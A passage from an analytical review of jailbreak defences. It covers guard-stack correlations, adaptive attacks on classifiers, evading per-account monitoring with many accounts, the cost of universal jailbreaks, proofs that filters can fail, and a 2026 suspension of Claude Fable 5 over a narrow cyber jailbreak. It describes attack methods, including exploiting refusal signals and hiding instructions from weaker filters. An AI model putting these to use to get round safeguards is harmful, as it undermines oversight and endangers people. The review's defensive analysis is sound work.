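Both targets are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and each attack was a single message, so the success rates would not apply to a current commercial system. The correlations might not either, because the method works only when attacks succeed fairly often. On Llama 2, the three baseline estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to use for comparison. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks on Llama 2 but also refused all 500 harmless prompts.

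The judge adds further uncertainty. When it assessed the same response twice, it changed its label 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers, labelling responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, agreed with it on 63 of 80 randomly chosen responses that the judge had labelled the same way each time. The main result still held when the researcher's labels replaced the judge's for 584 of the 2,400 search attack results. The baseline was then 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded it.

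Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found clearer differences between pairs when testing checks on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test used 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, which by the identity implies a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies did not reliably help.

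Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the two layers failed independently. This suggests that two different kinds of check can complement each other better than two language models. The intervals are wide, so Yang does not claim to have established independence. On another research team's collection of actions, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges failed together more often than independent layers would.

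Improving one layer didn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. Nobody in this study designed actions to evade these particular checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

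## Adaptive attackers and proofs: how far guard models can be trusted

Many of the tests so far used a fixed set of jailbreaks not adapted to the defence. Such a test estimates a guard's average performance on that set, but an attacker needs only one prompt to work and can keep revising it until it does. Suppose a guard misses one in 10,000 variants of an attack. A test with 1,000 variants would find no misses about 90% of the time, while an attacker who tried 100,000 could expect about ten to get through.

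*aiXamine* (2026), a collection of safety tests, illustrates how much a fixed set of jailbreaks can overstate a model's resistance. It scores models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 both scored above 99 on the fixed set. Against PAIR, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, Claude 4.5 scored 96 and Grok 4.1 scored 38. Gemini 3 scored 94.9 on the fixed set and 20 against PAIR.

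*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, June 2025) reported an attack that succeeded 71% of the time against a guard pipeline that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0%. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AISI, February 2026) reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

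These results are easy to over-read because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested each defence alone. They wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took. A service can still be reasonably safe if breaking it takes more resources than attackers have, so its safety depends largely on what it reveals and how it responds to repeated attempts.

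### What a guarded service reveals

An attacker can see from each reply whether the service blocked the request. AISI's attack needed no other information about the classifier, though it took about 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Some services also reveal which stage blocked a request, which lets an attacker work on one component at a time. A lock with three ten-position dials shows why this helps. It has 1,000 possible combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, 30 tries are enough to open it. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed the blocking stage, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect clues.

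Finally, a service that allows unlimited retries lets the attacker collect as much of this information as the search requires.

### Hiding which stage blocked

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the target model write the refusal when a guard blocks a request. Response times can also reveal which stage blocked a request, since a block at the input comes sooner than one at the output. They therefore suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. This would add little overhead in ordinary traffic, where guards block few requests.

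McKenzie and colleagues did not test these measures. The closest evidence is a second version of their attack, which they developed on a substitute pipeline. It succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 71% for the first version. The difference probably overstates the benefit of hiding the stage, because the substitute pipeline also used different guards. On the other hand, they saved time by checking which attacks worked against individual components of the real pipeline, which an outsider could not have done if the stages were hidden.

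The pipeline had an advantage in both cases because its guards were strict enough to refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests, which is too many for most services. But its output guard read only complete responses. McKenzie and colleagues say the second attack would not have worked against a guard that checks a response as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

Attackers can prepare more easily if they can download the guard or a closely related model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to restrict access to their guards and train them on private data. With an open guard such as Llama Guard, anyone can test prompts against a copy without the service noticing, but outside researchers can also find and report weaknesses.

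Hiding the stage would not have removed the information that AISI's attack used, because the attacker could still see whether the request went through. A service could make that information less reliable by adding randomness to the guard's decisions. But if the guard gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time, the majority verdict on five identical requests would still be right 94% of the time. Sending each request five times would make the attacker's search about five times as long, while the randomness would give ordinary users many more wrong decisions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's announcement, did not test guards whose verdicts vary much.

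### Watching patterns across many requests

AISI mainly recommends monitoring traffic in batches. Its attack is hard to stop by judging each request separately, but it produces many flags before it finds a working jailbreak. Davies and colleagues expect that some defences that work on single requests would slow the attack but not prevent it.

The simplest monitor counts flags per account. Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged about 0.05% of production traffic, so a user who sends 1,000 requests would average 0.5 flags. If flags were independent, only about one such user in 6,000 would get five or more. An attacker whose requests each had a 50% chance of being flagged would reach five flags after about ten requests.

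Some users get more false alarms than others. Anthropic's first classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations, and at that rate a chemist who had 1,000 such conversations would get about 34 flags. A service that suspended accounts after five flags would lose many chemists before it had caught all its attackers. To avoid this, it would have to compare users with others in the same field or have someone review the flagged conversations.

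An attacker can avoid a per-account count by using many accounts, so the service has to look for unusual patterns in the combined traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests such a method against attackers who query a model repeatedly to copy it. The detector turns each query into a vector and compares a window of recent queries with past harmless ones. It measures the difference using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two groups' averages after a mathematical transformation of the vectors. Its alarm threshold, like Gradient Cuff's, depends only on harmless traffic.

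The detector worked on 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, including windows that mixed several users. Mixing still weakens the signal. If P is normal traffic, A is the attacker's traffic and ε is the attacker's share of the window, then

MMD(P, (1 − ε)P + εA) = ε · MMD(P, A)

An attacker who sends 1% of the queries therefore produces 1% of the difference that those queries would produce alone, which makes the squared distance 10,000 times smaller. Random noise in the squared distance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries, so the window would have to be about 10,000 times as long to detect the attack equally well. On a large service, even 660,000 queries might be a small share of the traffic, so the monitor would need to group related accounts first.

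This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because copying a model and searching for a jailbreak produce different queries. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against its attack, but gives no results for those measures. Monitoring would also be less effective against the second attack by McKenzie and colleagues, which sent only 40 queries to the defended pipeline for each harmful request.

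### Account limits

The case for suspending accounts rests on AISI's judgement that the flags raised by its attack would probably have led to bans on standard accounts. AISI ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, so it did not test this.

If a service closed accounts after only a few flagged queries, accounts could easily become the attacker's main expense. AISI's 660,000 queries cost about $330, or one dollar for every 2,000. AISI does not report what share of them the classifiers flagged, but if it was half, an account closed after five flags would last about ten queries, and the attacker would need about 66,000 accounts. With a limit of 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300.

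A daily cap on queries instead delays the attacker. At 1,000 queries a day, the same search would take nearly two years on one account and about a week on 100 accounts. The benefit of either limit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Identity or payment checks could make this harder, but they would also exclude some legitimate users. Neither AISI's post nor its paper measures the effect.

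### Fast repair

A service that can't prevent every jailbreak can try to shorten how long each one works. If an attacker has to repeat a $330 search after each repair, repairing jailbreaks after one day instead of 30 raises the attacker's cost from $11 to $330 a day.

The best evidence in the sources discussed here on how quickly a guard can be updated still comes from Sangfor's system, which took 16 to 24 hours to retrain its guard after staff identified a threat. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a guard with a memory of past attacks, so it can recognise known patterns quickly without retraining. No published test has tried AISI's automated attack on either approach.

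Fixing one jailbreak does not necessarily stop the next. AISI describes its attack as a general method, not a flaw that developers can patch once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of jailbreaks, adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them for a similar reason. Companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying techniques often still work when reworded.

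Progress between two versions of Grok was also uneven in the comparison. An expert combined known techniques and found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number was about the same or higher on the newer model. It is unclear whether the improvement on biological threats came from a deliberate fix.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

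Timm and colleagues work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation that also employs several of the researchers who worked on STACK. In July 2026 they tested four companies' models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They also propose a minimal standard, which requires a model to use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that known or easily found jailbreaks of the kinds tested can't reliably produce usable help with these threats. A model that fails this standard is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block, though a model that meets it may still be insecure.

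The attacks combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They then narrowed these down separately for each model and subject:

1. Each combination faced eight harmful requests and had to succeed on at least half.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half.
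3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests for the subject. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
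| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the same random search, if one exists. The search found none in 1,000 random combinations, but up to about 0.4% of all combinations could still work. For cyber threats alone, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24.

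About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did not tailor their combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker might do better.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a human-labelled sample, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks but counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. If these error rates applied to every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The judge could also have missed a universal jailbreak in the two models where none was found, though Timm and colleagues had found very few individual successes on earlier Claude and GPT models.

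The prices cover only part of the cost of an attack. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and the judge checked whether the answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues also left attacks that adapt to the model's replies for a later version of the test because of their cost.

That exclusion matters most for the models that did best. AISI spent $330 on queries to find a universal jailbreak against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, far below the $14,000 bound for Claude Fable 5. The two figures are for different models and safeguard versions, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that the cost of a random search poorly predicts the cost of a better one. The $330 also leaves out the months AISI spent developing the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce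 it, even with AISI's help.

An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's, so strong guards on Claude or GPT do little to stop someone who can get equally useful help from Grok for $58. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends on the least protected model that is widely available and capable enough to help the attacker.

### How long AISI's experts need

AISI measures how much working time its own specialists need to jailbreak a system. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time needed has risen for some models and subjects. For biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, probably for the same comparison.

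In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had got past the hacking safeguards in OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stopped, since the subject and possibly the conditions were different. In his talk, Davies gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the subject can matter as much as the model.

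Davies reported that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. AISI attributed most of the difference between models to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Davies also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can run open-weight models without the developer's guards, monitoring or account limits.

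A few hours is a short time for a defence against weapons of mass destruction to last, but AISI's specialists have far more experience than the amateurs Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop. We can infer little from the figures about how long an amateur would take, or whether the service would suspend the account first.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the proof by June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

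Vassilev assumes that a guardrail works by computation and that prompts can have any length. He also assumes that adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt leaves it forbidden, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. He represents the guardrails as a checker C, which accepts a statement T only if it is true and comes with a valid proof p. The theorem says that for any such checker, there is a true statement T with

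C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of mathematical rules of sufficient power leaves some true statements unproved:

1. For a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
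2. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x. The program then outputs x.
3. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the whole program has only about 10,015 bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just accepted. The checker therefore never accepts a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

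Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this without further assumptions. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guard can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The search in step 2 even assumes that a program can identify the forbidden prompts. And a guard that blocks everything would let no forbidden prompt through, although the conclusion may well be true of useful guards.

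Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guard. In practice, nobody could write or check such a list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. A rule such as "never output this password" meets this condition if it covers only the exact string.

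Policies about what a program will do when it runs are a standard example of the second kind. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guards that check programs before an AI agent runs them. For any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no such guard can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. A finite list of banned programs can't cover all the dangerous ones either. A guard could block every dangerous program by allowing only a short list that people had verified as safe, but it would also reject many harmless programs.

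None of these results establishes how often a guard fails or how hard it is to find a failure. A guard that missed one prompt in a trillion would be imperfect under the theorems but might be good enough in practice. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a jailbreak. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparations to limit the damage, so that new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

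### Filters weaker than the model they protect

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider the computing power of the guard, which they call a filter. A guard is usually smaller than its target model, so the model may be able to decode a disguised request that the guard can't.

Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
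- The filter's designers can query the model but can't see its internal workings.
- The filter must let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of harmless ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of computations.

A well-known proposal for a time-lock puzzle asks for the value of

2^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes. The obvious method is to start with 2 and square it t times, and cryptographers believe that no one can do it much faster without knowing the primes. The puzzle's creator does know them, and can use them to shorten the calculation.

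Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. The attacker hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

Giving the filter more time doesn't always help. Two further theorems show that a filter can fail even if its computation may grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a limit that allows nearly all practical computation. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either through a shared secret key or through a public key that the filter also knows. Another theorem shows that filters that rewrite prompts, as semantic smoothing does, can also fail if a hidden signal can survive the rewriting.

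For output filters, the theorem concerns a malicious model whose answers look like those of a safe model but have harmful consequences. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even one that runs for longer than the model. This applies only when harm is hard to judge from the answer, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon are often closer to the easy case.

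The theorems prove that some models can defeat these filters, not that Claude, GPT or any other existing model does. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. Less extreme gaps in ability between filters and models also occur in practice. For example, WildGuard missed disguised requests that the models it protected could follow.

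Their broader conclusion, that developers can't make a model safe with external filters, means only that such filters can't guarantee safety. They can still stop most attacks and make the rest harder. The main theorem also leaves two options open. One is a guard about as powerful as the model, although this would cost more to run and raises the question of why anyone should trust the guard more than the model. The other is a guard with access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe. If the model has to work out a hidden instruction before following it, its activations may reveal that instruction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will recognise it.

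## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, after learning of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for all users for nearly three weeks. At the time, developers and governments had no agreed method for judging how serious a particular jailbreak was. They need one because no developer can rule out every jailbreak.

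### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic guarded it with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). These classifiers covered more subjects than Anthropic's earlier ones.

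When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also keeps 30 days of traffic, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests, as AISI recommends.

After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that the cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

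| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

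The boundary between the two middle categories is hard for a classifier to apply. Whether a search for flaws is high-risk depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which may not be clear from the request. Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, so the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

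The tests before launch mostly concerned universal jailbreaks or known techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. These tests could all have missed a new jailbreak that worked only on a narrow kind of request.

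### From the order to the return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government's order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

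These dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension ended on 30 June if one goes by the government's decision, or on 1 July if one goes by users' access. The start date can also differ by a day because it was already 13 June in much of Asia when the order arrived.

The Commerce Department issued the order under its national security powers over exports. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude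 Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

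Export controls were poorly suited to this problem. The order left American users free to exploit the bypass, and it also covered Mythos 5, which approved users could already use without the cyber safeguards. The bypass alone therefore doesn't explain the order's scope.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked only one specific kind of behaviour, and that it gave attackers nothing new. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic argued that a narrow one should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that if governments applied this standard to every company, they would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The proofs in the previous section only partly support Anthropic's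 view that full robustness is "probably impossible".

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to show that the bypass provided no unique capability. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have tried to get the most out of it. A stronger test would check whether Fable 5, with the bypass, could find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on the suspension describes such a test.

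Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also fits finding flaws better than it fits writing an exploit. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but it classes writing exploits as high-risk and intends to block it. The statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the exploit was first mentioned in the post of 30 June. The exploit could still have been harmless in practice, since weaker models could write it too. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a jailbreak by the type of task it unlocks or by what it lets people do that existing tools don't.

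Narrow jailbreaks also arguably deserve more concern in cybersecurity than in weapons development. Anthropic earlier argued for concentrating on universal jailbreaks on the grounds that an amateur needs help with many steps to build a biological or chemical weapon. A cyberattack can require far fewer steps. A jailbreak that did nothing except reveal one unknown flaw in widely used software could still lead to great damage.

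The government also had to act before it could know how far the bypass extended. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A short suspension while experts tested the bypass would have been easier to defend than an order without stated reasons or a published process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent, fair procedure based on technical facts.

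### What outsiders checked

Amazon's researchers found the bypass independently of Anthropic's red team, but Anthropic itself made the comparison with weaker models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted that Techzine knew very little about the details.

CAISI, which had also tested Anthropic's earlier classifiers, tested Fable 5's safeguards as they were before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic gave no figures and didn't describe the tests, so readers can't tell whether CAISI assessed the bypass itself or only the safeguards in general.

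FAR.AI's July test, in which Fable 5 held up, is more independent, but FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, so the result provides little evidence about the repair of a narrow one. Anthropic has since released newer versions, the latest of which is *Claude Fable 5.2*, according to its product page. Results for Fable 5 may not apply to the newer versions' safeguards.

### The new classifier

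Anthropic closed the gap by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't state the number of attempts or how much their wording varied.

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. Such successes would matter less if the answers are as unhelpful as Anthropic says. A bigger question is how well the classifier handles variants of the technique.

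Anthropic doesn't report how long the new classifier took to build. The 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls also included negotiations and government testing, so they are a poor guide to how fast a developer can fix a guard model.

### Rerouting instead of refusing

The service sends requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8, as it has done with flagged requests since the launch. Users whose requests are wrongly flagged still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Because false flags do less harm this way, the service can flag more requests.

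In the earlier example of a guard's threshold, a miss cost 99 times as much as a false refusal, so blocking was worthwhile above a 1% probability of harm. If rerouting reduces the cost of a false flag to a fifth, the threshold becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 99) ≈ 0.2%

This calculation assumes that the weaker model is safe to use on the flagged requests. Rerouting limits an attacker to what Opus 4.8 can and will provide, so it protects against capabilities that only Fable 5 has. But Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, so an attacker whose request the new classifier blocked might get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stopped the request.

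The notice to the user also helps attackers, because it reveals that a classifier has raised a flag, which is all the information that AISI's automated attack needed. Switching models silently would hide this, but it would also mislead honest users about which model answered. Anthropic had already met strong opposition to hidden limits in another of Fable 5's safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage".

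### What false flags cost a developer

Anthropic acknowledged in its 12 June statement that users had complained before the suspension that the safeguards were too broad. The repair made this worse because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how often this happens, but users would soon notice even a 1% error rate.

A developer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would get 200 × 0.01 = 2 false flags a day on average. If the flags were independent, the chance of at least one on a given day would be

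1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The developer would therefore have a day without a false flag only about once a week. Plain refusals would leave two requests a day unanswered, while rerouting would get both answered by Opus 4.8. If nine in ten of those answers were good enough, the developer would lose one useful answer every five days.

Anthropic's launch figure is harder to interpret because it is per session, not per request. If a session has 20 requests, a flag in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests, or one every two days for this developer. If they flagged 1% of requests, 18% of sessions would contain a flag.

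Real flags would not be spread so evenly. Someone who maintains login software would probably see many more of them than someone who designs web pages. A flag can also matter more when the model works alone on a long task, since a weaker answer at one step may cause errors in later ones.

### A bounty for new jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

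Reporting channels affect who learns of a jailbreak first. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argued that companies must give outside researchers effective ways to report weaknesses, because finding and fixing them at scale requires outside help. It also argued, citing the Fable 5 case, that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are still dangerous. The case shows how strongly a government may react to a narrow jailbreak, but it is weak evidence that such jailbreaks are dangerous, given what the weaker models could do.

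### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
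- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, so the draft allows for the main danger of narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

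Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

By this method, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic thus drafted a scale whose decisive criterion matches its own defence in the dispute. The criterion is reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little extra harm. But a jailbreak's rating can also fall because a competitor has released a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the jailbreak is still as useful to an attacker.

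In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is loosely comparable to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each criterion:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
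|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

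The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A plain sum can give a fairly high total to a jailbreak that adds little capability but is public and easy to use, and these limits should prevent that. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero can still be harmful, but companies should handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

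Tom's Hardware noted that the Forum's version strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum will also test the framework on different jailbreaks.

The framework is meant to help companies decide which cyber jailbreaks to fix first. A government could also use its ratings to decide whether to intervene, but the government and the company would need the same evidence to agree on a score. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and it had to work out for itself which report had led to the order.
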